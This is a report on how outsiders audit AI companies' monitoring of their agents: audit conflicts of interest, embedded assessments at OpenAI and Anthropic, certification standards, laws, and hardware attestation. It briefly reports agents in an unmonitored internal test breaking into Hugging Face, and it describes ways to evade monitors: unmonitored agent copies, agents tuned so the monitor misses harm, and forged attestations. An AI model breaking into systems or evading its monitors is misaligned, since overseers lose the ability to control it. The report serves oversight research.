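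TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. These figures show that TRUSTe did some checking, but don't measure how many untrustworthy sites it certified. The two sides were also measuring different things, since a site can ask for proper consent to use personal data and still be unsafe in other ways. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

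In a complaint it settled with TRUSTe in 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had promised to recertify companies every year but failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became for-profit in 2008. The missed checks began before that change, so non-profit status evidently did not prevent them.

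TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed recertification, which may have been cheaper than doing the checks. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March. The order also barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process and required more detailed records of its work on children's privacy. Any penalty for breaking the order would come too late to help people who had already relied on an outdated seal.

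### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies get security certifications. Many of its clients want a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm assesses a company's security controls. Business customers often ask for one before signing a contract.

In March 2026, an anonymous employee of one of the start-up's clients published accusations of fraud, drawing on leaked documents and the experience of several other clients. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleged that the start-up gave clients fabricated evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place. The start-up also allegedly wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review, and the audit firms then approved them. More than 99% of clients in the previous six months had allegedly used one of two audit firms.

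If this is true, the auditors' independence was a formality. Many clients would have been victims, but some also stood to gain from an easy audit. DeepDelver admits that the writer's own company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it lacked the time to rewrite them. That company's customers would then have been among the people misled, though they had no part in choosing Delve or the audit firm.

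The price was another warning sign. DeepDelver says Delve cut its offer from $15,000 to $6,000 while adding a second certification and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems. Spending the whole $6,000 on testing would have paid for it at only $30 an hour and left nothing for the audits. The Gujarat auditors had also been charging less than their work should have cost.

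Delve denies the accusations. According to The Tech (2026), its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the posts a mix of fabricated claims, selective screenshots and data taken out of context. Inc. reports that Delve attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. According to Infinity Compliance, the company also said it had never signed an audit report and that independent auditors made the final decisions. But an auditor's signature doesn't prove that the auditor did the work. An investigator could check who did it by comparing the draft conclusions with the auditors' own notes and the times at which they opened the evidence.

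TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that Delve has since removed audit firms that did not meet its standards, offered active customers free repeat audits, and said its templates for items such as board minutes were only starting points. Kaushik apologised and wrote that the company had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standard. Several clients announced that they were leaving, and Delve parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it. None of this proves the central allegation of deliberate fraud, which Delve still disputes.

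In the US, accounting firms also review one another's work. Firms in the peer review programme of the AICPA, the national accountancy body, need a review every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). CertPro reports that, under new guidance, reviewers are asked to examine several SOC 2 audits at firms that do many of them, and to look at how the firms use templates and automated processes. Comparing several audits can reveal copied conclusions that a reviewer might miss in a single report. But a firm that issues hundreds of reports a year could still issue many bad ones between reviews.

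### How far reputation protects an audit

Auditors often argue that they have too much to lose from a false report. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* describes the same defence for rating agencies, which is that no single fee could be worth losing investors' confidence. The argument depends on how likely a false report is to be discovered and how much business the auditor would then lose.

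Suppose an audit firm has 50 equally valuable clients and finds that one client's monitor is much weaker than declared. An honest report would carry a 50% chance of losing that client, an expected loss of 0.5 clients. If all 50 clients would leave after outsiders discovered a false report, the firm would expect to lose fewer clients by reporting honestly as long as the chance of discovery is above 0.5/50, or 1%. If only a tenth of them would leave, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 0.5/5, or 10%. Some clients may even prefer an auditor known to be lenient.

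The defence is also weaker when an auditor depends on a few large clients. A firm that audits only four AI laboratories could lose an eighth of its expected business by giving one of them a negative report. Even if a scandal would lose it all four clients, honest reporting is more profitable only if the chance of a dishonest report being discovered is above 12.5%.

Delve's reputation suffered after a leak, which no customer could have counted on. Moody's and S&P remained the two major rating agencies after the financial crisis, although both settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage-backed securities, as *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes. Concern for their reputations may have restrained them somewhat, but it did not prevent the inflated ratings.

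A stronger argument is that a repeat auditor knows the client better. Measuring dust follows a standard procedure, but an auditor of an agent's monitor has to learn which tools the agent can use, how the judge's instructions have changed and where activity might escape monitoring. A new auditor could spend the first month finding the logs. The evidence that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate also suggests that access and familiarity are valuable.

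Familiarity can bias even an honest auditor. Duflo and colleagues discuss psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. They also cite Griffin and Tang's study of one rating agency, where the internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business. A developer could therefore keep its regular auditor for the detailed work and have an unrelated assessor recheck a random sample of the results.

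### Five decisions in an audit of a monitor

| Decision | If the developer controls it | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | It can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one | A regulator or insurer assigns one at random from a list of qualified firms |
| Who pays? | The auditor's future income depends on a satisfied client | Developers pay into a fund, which pays auditors a fixed fee |
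| Who sets the scope? | It can leave out the riskiest activity | A common standard sets the minimum, and the auditor can add to it |
| Who rechecks the work? | It has little reason to pay for a second opinion | An unrelated assessor repeats a random sample of the tests |
| Who sees the report? | It can withhold a bad result | The auditor sends the full report to a regulator or insurer as well |

Random assignment would be difficult at first because few firms have the skills, and some of those may work for a competing developer. A developer could have the right to reject an auditor for a specific conflict, such as a contract with a rival, but not for being strict with another client. Outside assessors have begun working at AI companies, which should gradually increase the number of qualified auditors.

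An audit's scope deserves as much attention as the choice of auditor. If OpenAI had commissioned an audit of only its internal coding monitor in June 2026, even an independent auditor could have given the monitor a good report weeks before agents in an unmonitored test broke into Hugging Face. Before agreeing on what to test, an auditor therefore needs a list of all the developer's agents, including those the developer thinks need no monitoring.

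Audits of monitors should be easier to recheck than audits of factories. The Gujarat inspectors usually returned within a couple of weeks, by which time a plant's emissions could have changed. A second assessor of a monitor can examine the same transcripts as the first, provided the developer has kept them unaltered. If the first auditor wrongly passed 29% of cases, a second assessor who rechecked ten at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one error. If the first auditor wrongly passed only 5%, the second would need to recheck about 60 cases for a 95% chance. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, so errors are more suspicious if nearly all of them favour the developer.

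A developer that controls who sees the report can also commission several audits and publish only the most favorable one. If a mediocre monitor has a 50% chance of passing any one audit, and the results are independent, it has an 87.5% chance of passing at least one of three. If auditors had to register each audit before starting it, readers could see that some had gone unpublished. The recipient of a report also needs the power to act on it. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, but a customer who receives a worrying report on an agent's monitor may only be able to cancel its contract.

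## Outside assessment of agent monitors at AI companies

An auditor can judge a monitor only from what the developer reveals, and until 2026 the largest AI companies revealed very little about how they monitored their own agents. Outside evaluators mostly tested a model over the internet shortly before its release. These tests could show them a good deal about the model, but not whether the company was monitoring the copies that ran on its own computers.

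In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does embedded assessments, so it has an interest in the argument, but the argument is sound. The agents were taking an internal test, and an outsider testing a finished model could not have discovered that OpenAI's reasoning monitors weren't running on that test.

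### What an assessor can check from inside

An embedded assessor can check coverage by sending harmless test activity through the company's live systems and looking for it in the monitor's records. The assessor can also read the rules that exempt some activity from monitoring or send it to a cheaper monitor. An outsider has only the coverage percentage that the company publishes.

Charnock and colleagues list other things an assessor could examine. The assessor could compare how the company has configured its monitors with its declared policy, and check whether its reported catch and false-alarm rates are accurate. The assessor could also count the alarms that later filters discard, and use incident logs to find out how long each alarm waited for a reviewer and what the staff then did.

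Suppose an assessor plants 100 staged harmful actions in ordinary agent sessions across a company. The monitor covers 90 of them and flags 72. The filters pass 24 of the flagged actions to a person, who reviews 18 in time to prevent harm. Only 18% of the staged actions would then get a timely review. The filters lose 48 actions, more than coverage gaps, missed flags and slow reviews combined, so the assessor could tell the developer to fix the filters first.

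Interviews can reveal problems that these tests miss. An engineer may know that the monitor often crashes on Fridays, or that a colleague turned off a noisy rule last month without recording the change. Charnock and colleagues recommend combining interviews with documents and direct tests, so an assessor can check each against the others.

Apollo proposes that outside assessors organise their work around the developer's own safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. monika_j and Hobbhahn apply this approach to monitoring with six claims. The first is that monitors run in every internal setting where the company uses its models, which a single unmonitored setting would disprove. The approach works less well if the developer can choose claims too vague to disprove.

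The first embedded assessments were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of its internal monitors. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues report that early assessment at Anthropic found weaknesses the company had not known about, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports the same of a later exercise at OpenAI.

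### The terms GovAI's paper recommends

The GovAI-led paper by Charnock and colleagues recommends giving assessors the same access as employees who do similar work, such as the company's own risk assessors. The company should also grant requests for further access unless it has a specific reason not to, which it should explain to the assessor. Assessors may need to make such requests because they can't list every useful document before learning how the systems work.

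The paper also recommends that assessments run continuously. A fixed period is easier to plan, but assessors may run out of time just as they find something interesting. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed four more to clarify questions and deal with gaps in what they had received. Even a thorough one-off assessment soon goes out of date, because companies keep changing their models, agents' tools and monitors.

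Other industries already have permanent on-site inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at each power plant, and the OCC keeps examiners at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Long familiarity can make inspectors less critical, so Charnock et al. suggest that inspectors' colleagues who don't work at the company review the findings. Staff can also hide information from on-site inspectors, as U.S. Bank's did when they concealed its alert limits from the OCC for years. This is a good reason for assessors to test systems directly instead of relying on what managers tell them.

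A company that decides when it is assessed may invite assessors when it expects a good result. Surprise inspections would help, but they are difficult for visiting assessors, who may need background checks, company laptops and an escort. A permanent team of assessors would already have most of this, so it could check a monitor's settings at any time without much disruption.

The paper proposes that assessors publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely make it look bad, and the assessors would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. The company would then publish a response explaining which recommendations it accepts and when it will carry them out.

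The paper also discusses an exit clause, which would let a company block publication of the findings. This might persuade more companies to take part. But the companies with the worst results would have the most reason to use it, so the published reports would make the industry's monitoring look better than it is. The clause would be less misleading if the public still learned that the company had been assessed and had blocked the report.

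Serious findings also need to reach someone who can act on them. The paper recommends making a senior safety employee responsible for the company's response and referring unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. Eventually, assessors could take the most serious cases to a government agency. Anthropic fixed one of METR's findings within 24 hours, but METR's public account describes no procedure for handling a refusal.

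Companies may reasonably worry that assessors will overhear trade secrets, and that a court will force them to hand over an outsider's report, as can sometimes happen and did happen to Capital One after a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, companies that agree to them take on risks that their rivals can avoid by refusing. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, company-managed devices and a waiting period before assessors can join a competitor. They accept that companies will have to bear much of the remaining legal and reputational risk, because an assessment has little value if it can never embarrass the company.

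### OpenAI's four pilots

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), OpenAI announced embedded assessments by four organisations. The table shows how much each assessment is likely to reveal about agent monitors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Relevance to agent monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | High: it covers agents' behaviour in internal use and the chance of detecting it |
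| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Low: it mainly helps OpenAI's researchers find problems in training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error), then monitors in a planned second assessment | High, if the second assessment goes ahead |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception and cheating | Indirect: it examines tests of models, not the monitors on working agents |

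Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as having only "preliminarily agreed" to METR's second assessment. The first will include monitoring records from the training run, and METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. But training records may reveal little about how OpenAI responds when an agent doing ordinary work triggers an alarm.

Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI is the largest whose length and staffing are public. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work within OpenAI for four months. They will publish two reports, one on training and one on tests, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for their conclusions, but it cannot ask them to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain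 how any removals affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo's team in conversation. The team can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule makes some sense because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But it would make it hard to report that several engineers had warned about a gap in monitoring if nobody wrote the warnings down. As in the bank cases, such warnings can be the best evidence that a company knew about a problem and chose not to fix it.

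*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the non-profit research organisation Transluce, gives unusually detailed terms for a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI will provide workspace, devices and computing power, but Transluce and its staff will take no payment. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

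Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders cannot test those models, so the public will not see some findings that only an embedded assessor could provide. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has some authority over the company but is not an outside body. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee.

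Goodfire is a less conventional choice. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, and it will publish some results as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's help may still be valuable, and turning down the offer is some evidence of independence. But a company that its client recently tried to buy would not normally qualify as an independent auditor.

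OpenAI's published protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which restrict people from moving to certain jobs too soon after an assessment. They also provide for a period between the private report of a problem and its publication. In September, OpenAI had already listed time to fix problems among seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay is sensible because describing an unfixed gap could help someone exploit it. The delay need not hide how long the monitor was weak if the report gives the dates on which the gap opened, the assessor found it and the company fixed it.

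### Employee-level access, promised and delivered

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar commitment, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that independent evaluators would have access like that of employees. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to what employees have.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticises the assessors' narrow scopes. She says only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

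That last rule could be a serious problem, because an employee who thinks a manager has weakened a monitor has good reason to keep a conversation with an assessor from the company. OpenAI may have wanted only to stop trade secrets from leaking, but the rule would still discourage that employee. Assessors could partly solve this by interviewing a random sample of the monitoring staff, so that talking to an assessor would not mark anyone as a complainant.

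OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Transluce also expects to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details.

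Starting with limited pilots is reasonable, because nobody has much practice at these assessments and giving dozens of outsiders unrestricted access to an AI laboratory's code and data on the first day would be reckless. But Altman did not promise a limited pilot. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments and thinks OpenAI picked good organisations, though he argues that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the assessments as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

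EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers warned the restrictions could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. In that case, the absence of a bad finding should not reassure readers. If Apollo could examine only half of the relevant records and found no subversion in them, it could conclude little about the other half, especially if OpenAI chose which half to share.

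### Where Anthropic's commitment stands

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his commitment first. He promised an outside review team ongoing access, with desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors. He also proposed limiting redactions to information that was commercially or security sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party. The company could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable.

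METR has since carried out a high-access assessment at Anthropic, but it concerned how much AI speeds up the company's research, not how well the company monitors its agents. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than Amodei proposed. METR could say when Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it.

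METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, and Amodei's narrower limits would probably also have allowed it. A table in METR's report lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

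METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so the redactions matter more than they would if the evidence were clear-cut. If a monitor failed 40 of 100 tests, readers could accept that figure without seeing every transcript. But when a conclusion depends on how assessors weigh ambiguous evidence, readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust the assessors' judgement.

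A single study of research speed also falls well short of a permanent team that can inspect monitors. Anthropic has shown that it will give METR access and let it publish conclusions. It could go further by letting the permanent team choose its own questions and by adopting Amodei's redaction limits in a signed agreement, so that abandoning them later would be a breach of contract.

### How independent the assessors are

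The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, sets minimum conditions for outside assessments in its AEF-1 standard. Citing the forum, Charnock and colleagues say that assessors should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties with the developer, and accept no pay that depends on what they find. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

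A standard written by evaluators makes assessments easier to compare, because readers can see whether one company imposed a restriction on its assessor that another did not. But such a standard will naturally focus on how developers might interfere with evaluators, and may cover the evaluators' own conflicts of interest less thoroughly.

The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman has raised objections about assessors' past employment at AI companies, the prospect of job offers from those companies, the donors who support assessment organisations, and the assessors' dependence on the companies for future access.

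Past employment is the hardest of these conflicts to avoid. Few people understand how a large AI company monitors its agents, and many of those who do learned by working at one. Charnock and colleagues argue that excluding everyone with past connections would be impractical and undesirable, and prefer disclosure. Disclosure seems right for someone who left a company years ago. But a person who helped build a monitor, or who still owns shares in its developer, should not assess it, even with full disclosure.

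An assessor who hopes to work at OpenAI next year may hesitate to describe its monitoring as careless, even if they never end up taking a job there. US law bars certain senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave their agency, from taking paid work at banks they supervised. A similar rule for AI assessors would make them harder to recruit, particularly if AI companies pay much more than non-profits do. Assessment organisations could compensate staff for the waiting period if they had the funding.

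That money often comes from donors, who may have interests of their own. A donor with a large stake in an AI company raises the same concern as the Moody's shareholders whose companies received more favourable ratings. Donors can also bias assessments in the other direction. If a foundation supports an organisation because it thinks AI is dangerous, an alarming report may make the organisation's next grant more likely than a reassuring one would. Publishing the names of major donors would let readers consider both possibilities.

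Dependence on future access may be the most serious objection, because it remains even when an assessor is unpaid. Transluce hopes to carry out a broader assessment of OpenAI in 2027, and OpenAI can decline. An assessor known for its access to AI companies could lose much of its influence if one of them stopped inviting it. METR has nevertheless published findings that were probably unwelcome to both Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies have since worked with it again. This record is encouraging, but so far it covers only a few assessments in a year when both companies wanted to look open.

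An assessor may also have a product to sell. Apollo offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, so a report that a developer's monitors were inadequate could help advertise Watcher. Apollo's experience of building monitors presumably also makes it a better assessor. A developer could ask an organisation that sells no monitors to recheck a sample of Apollo's findings, and could require Apollo not to offer it Watcher for a year.

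AEF-1 and similar rules can reduce these problems, but assessors will still depend on developers for access as long as each developer decides whom to admit. A law giving qualified assessors a right of entry would end that dependence. So would an agreement among several AI companies to accept whichever assessor a common body sent them, modeled on the random assignment that worked in Gujarat.

### Certificates for businesses that sell agents

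Embedded assessments suit a few very large AI companies. An online shop with an AI support agent is unlikely to host a team of researchers for four months, and its customers are more likely to ask for a certificate than for an embedded assessment.

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. Its creator, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also works on insuring agents. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. An accredited audit firm checks whether a company seeking certification has the required controls, such as limits on unsafe tool calls and logs of what the agent does. Certification also requires repeated technical tests of the agent.

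Companies can pair AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, the kind at issue in the Delve case. SOC 2 covers controls such as how a company approves changes to its software. A Type 1 report describes those controls on one date, while a Type 2 report tests whether they worked over a period of months. A Type 2 report could be quite useful for a monitor. If the company's controls require two people to approve any change to a threshold, the accountant can check a sample of past changes to see whether two people approved each one.

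The two assessments could therefore cover both the agent's behaviour and the process for changing its monitor. However, neither shows whether the threshold is strict enough. A company could follow its approval process perfectly and still have two managers approve a threshold that misses half of all harmful actions. A customer who cares about this should ask for the miss rate from the technical tests and the date of the last change to the settings.

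Much of the advice to get both certificates comes from firms that sell them. Schellman, for example, performs SOC 2 examinations and was the first firm accredited to audit against AIUC-1. Such firms know the subject well, but they earn more when a client buys both assessments and have little reason to point out that a certificate may not cover the threshold. The company seeking the certificate also chooses and pays the audit firm, as in most of the audit markets in the previous section.

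AIUC-1 could be stricter than an ordinary certificate because it is tied to insurance. An insurer that certifies a poor monitor loses money on the agent's mistakes if it bears a substantial part of the losses itself. If other insurers bear most of the losses and the certifier earns more from each new customer, the certifier has the same reason to be lenient that TRUSTe had. Before relying on the insurance as a sign of quality, a customer would need to know who pays the claims and whether the policy covers harm to people outside the company.

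### What laws and official commitments require

Most existing rules have developers write down their own approach to safety but set no standard for an agent's monitor. Some of these rules also require a check that the developer followed that approach.

| Rule | Does it reach monitor settings? | Who picks the assessor? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Only if an assessment under it includes them | OpenAI chose its own |
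| Illinois SB 315 | Only as far as the developer's safety framework covers them | The developer |
| California SB 53 | Only as far as the developer's framework or risk summaries cover them | No outside audit required |
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly, as safeguards around a model | The developer |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Partly, through rules on oversight, logs and monitoring plans | For most uses, nobody: the provider assesses itself |

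The White House accord relies on companies' commitments. OpenAI says its embedded assessments fulfil its commitments under the accord, although it selected the assessors and agreed the scope with them. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that OpenAI's recent firings show the danger of relying on such commitments. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, and so sees more cases that went wrong than cases that went well. But the argument is relevant to monitors, because embedded assessors depend on employees who are willing to describe problems.

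Illinois goes further than the other US rules in the table. SB 315 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use outside assessors. They must also hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with these requirements. Such an audit could reveal that a developer monitored only some of its internal agents after promising to monitor all of them. But the developer picks the auditor, and the audit would be much less useful if the developer had promised very little.

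California's SB 53 requires developers to have a framework that addresses the risk of a model used internally getting around its oversight. Developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries give officials regular information about internal agents, but the developers write them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a monitor let an agent leak a shop's order records, the harm would fall far below that threshold.

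The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for makers of general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when a company has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The evaluations focus on models, and the code doesn't require evaluators to work inside the company. An evaluator could therefore meet the code's requirements without learning which internal agents go unmonitored.

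The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to more than the largest AI companies. They cover AI used for listed purposes, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who can get credit. The provider must design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight, and must write a plan for monitoring its performance after sale. For most of the listed purposes, the provider checks its own compliance, but an outside body has a role for some biometric systems.

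A company that sells a recruitment agent would therefore write the monitoring plan, carry it out and judge whether it was good enough. This is the same conflict of interest as in the rest of agent monitoring, but the rules also require documents and logs, which authorities can demand after an incident and compare with what happened. The online shop's support agent would usually not count as high-risk, so these rules would not apply to it.

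These duties were due to begin in August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for systems with the listed uses, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. For now, outsiders cannot enforce the EU's main rules on monitoring high-risk AI.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. The bill would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. The government would choose the testers, so developers could not hire a lenient auditor. But the bill concentrates on the dangers of the AI systems themselves, so testers could still overlook a monitor's threshold.

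With fairly small changes, Illinois' audit could cover agent monitors. The state could require each framework to list the developer's internal agents and give coverage and catch rates for their monitors, and it could assign the auditors itself. The auditor would have specific figures to check, and the developer could no longer make the audit easier by promising less or hiring a different auditor.

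## Hardware proof that a declared monitor ran

An assessor who inspects a monitor in March cannot tell whether the developer still runs it with the same settings in April. Some hardware can provide evidence for each response an agent gives by signing a statement of which code was running. This is a form of attestation, in which a party or device other than the developer signs a statement that a specified monitor or setting was in use.

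AI companies currently offer outsiders very little proof of this kind. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model, instructions and safety classifiers behind a response were the ones the company had tested.

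### Hashes, signatures and protected hardware

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a different one. If the online shop publishes the hash of its monitor's configuration and later changes the threshold from 80 to 60, the new file's hash won't match the published one.

A digital signature shows who issued a document and that nobody has altered it since. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

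A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that runs code isolated from the rest of the machine. Phones use TEEs for fingerprint checks, and cloud companies rent out servers that have them. The hardware hashes the code as it loads. It can then sign a document containing that hash with a key that the person running the code cannot normally obtain.

### From a public monitor to a signed response

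Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, apply this to a developer that advertises a public monitor but might skip or alter it. The developer also wants to keep its agent's instructions secret. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The developer loads a public program into a TEE. The program contains the monitor, its configuration and the code that sends the agent's traffic through it. The hardware hashes all of this.
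2. The developer then loads its private agent, which the hash does not cover.
3. A user sends a message. The program runs the agent, applies the monitor to its inputs, tool calls and outputs, and computes a second hash from the user's message and the final response.
4. The hardware signs a document containing both hashes, and the program returns it with the response.
5. The user recomputes the first hash from the published program and the second from the conversation, and compares them with the signed document. The user also checks the signature with the hardware company's public key.

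The second hash stops the developer from attaching a genuine document from a monitored conversation to a response that never went through the monitor. A demonstration on Telegram hashed only the response, so it proves that the monitored program produced the text, but not which question the text answered.

### Tampering, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a rented Amazon server. They then changed a line of the monitor's code in ten trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the response in another 100. The user's checks detected every change. Hashes and signatures should guarantee this, so the result mainly shows that the researchers put the parts together correctly.

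The protected hardware made each step 25–38% slower.

| Step | Ordinary server | With the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent's response, content test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Agent's response, factual test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing the signed document took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 0.005 seconds. Few people chatting with a support agent would notice the delay.

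The server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary server that could run the same agent. It cost more mainly because the whole program has to stay in memory, which requires a larger machine. But the difference is only about $130 a month. In the earlier example of two competing companies, each customer who could confirm that a strict monitor was there would pay $2 a month more than the monitor costs, so 67 customers would cover the extra server cost.

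### Valid proofs for harmful messages

One of the monitors in the experiment, the guard model Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe cases. Each case it missed could still come with a valid proof that the monitor had run. Jin and colleagues rightly warn developers not to advertise proof of execution as proof of safety. The 54% comes from a test on chat messages, so a monitor designed for agents' actions might do much better or worse.

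A valid proof shows that the declared code and settings were in use for this response and that nobody changed the response afterwards, but the policy may still be bad. A developer could put DefenseClaw in a TEE with the judge model off and blocking disabled, and prove to every customer that this monitor had run.

The proof also does not cover activity outside the TEE. The shop could run a second, unmonitored copy of its agent for other work. A customer with a valid proof for a chat reply would not know whether the monitor had checked an email the agent sent to someone else, and the recipient of that email would have no proof.

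One way to close this gap is to make actions depend on proofs. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a hub that evaluates an agent's proposed actions against a policy. When a decision depends on a calculation, the agent can submit proof that it used approved code, and the hub accepts only verified results. An email provider could similarly refuse to send the shop agent's messages without proof that an approved monitor had cleared them. Emails that bypassed the monitor would then not be sent, and the shop would quickly notice.

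Users also have to trust the hardware. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server can forge attestations from widely used processors, a kind of attack that Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against. The risk therefore depends on who houses the machine. An AI laboratory with its own data centre has physical access to every machine it runs, unlike the shop, which rents its server from Amazon. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) makes the related point that attestation offers no protection against a company that controls the entire attestation system.

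Relying on an outside model service is a less obvious weakness. In the experiment, Llama Guard 3 ran outside the TEE, and the protected program sent it text through a commercial service and acted on the reply. The proof can show that the program contacted the right service, but not which model produced the reply. Abraham and Bucknall found that one DeepSeek model name had pointed to ten successive releases over 19 months, so the model a monitor relies on could change without any change to the monitor's code. A developer could avoid this by running the model inside the TEE too, which would take a more powerful machine.

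Finally, a developer can study a public monitor and build an agent whose harmful behaviour the monitor tends not to flag.

### Attaching a test result to the proof

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses TEEs to prove how well a model did on a test. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test. The auditor then loads the encrypted test into a TEE, and the developer loads its encrypted model, so neither sees the other's material. The program in the TEE runs the test and publishes a signed document that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test. When someone later uses the model, the hardware can prove that it is the same model that was tested.

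The researchers tested a small language model on standard benchmarks, but the method should also work for monitors. An auditor could replace the benchmark with 1,000 staged transcripts, and a customer would receive proof that the monitor had run and had caught, say, 54% of the harmful ones. The developer would not see the transcripts, so it could not tune the monitor to them. The auditor would still need to replace them occasionally, because repeated scores reveal something about the test.

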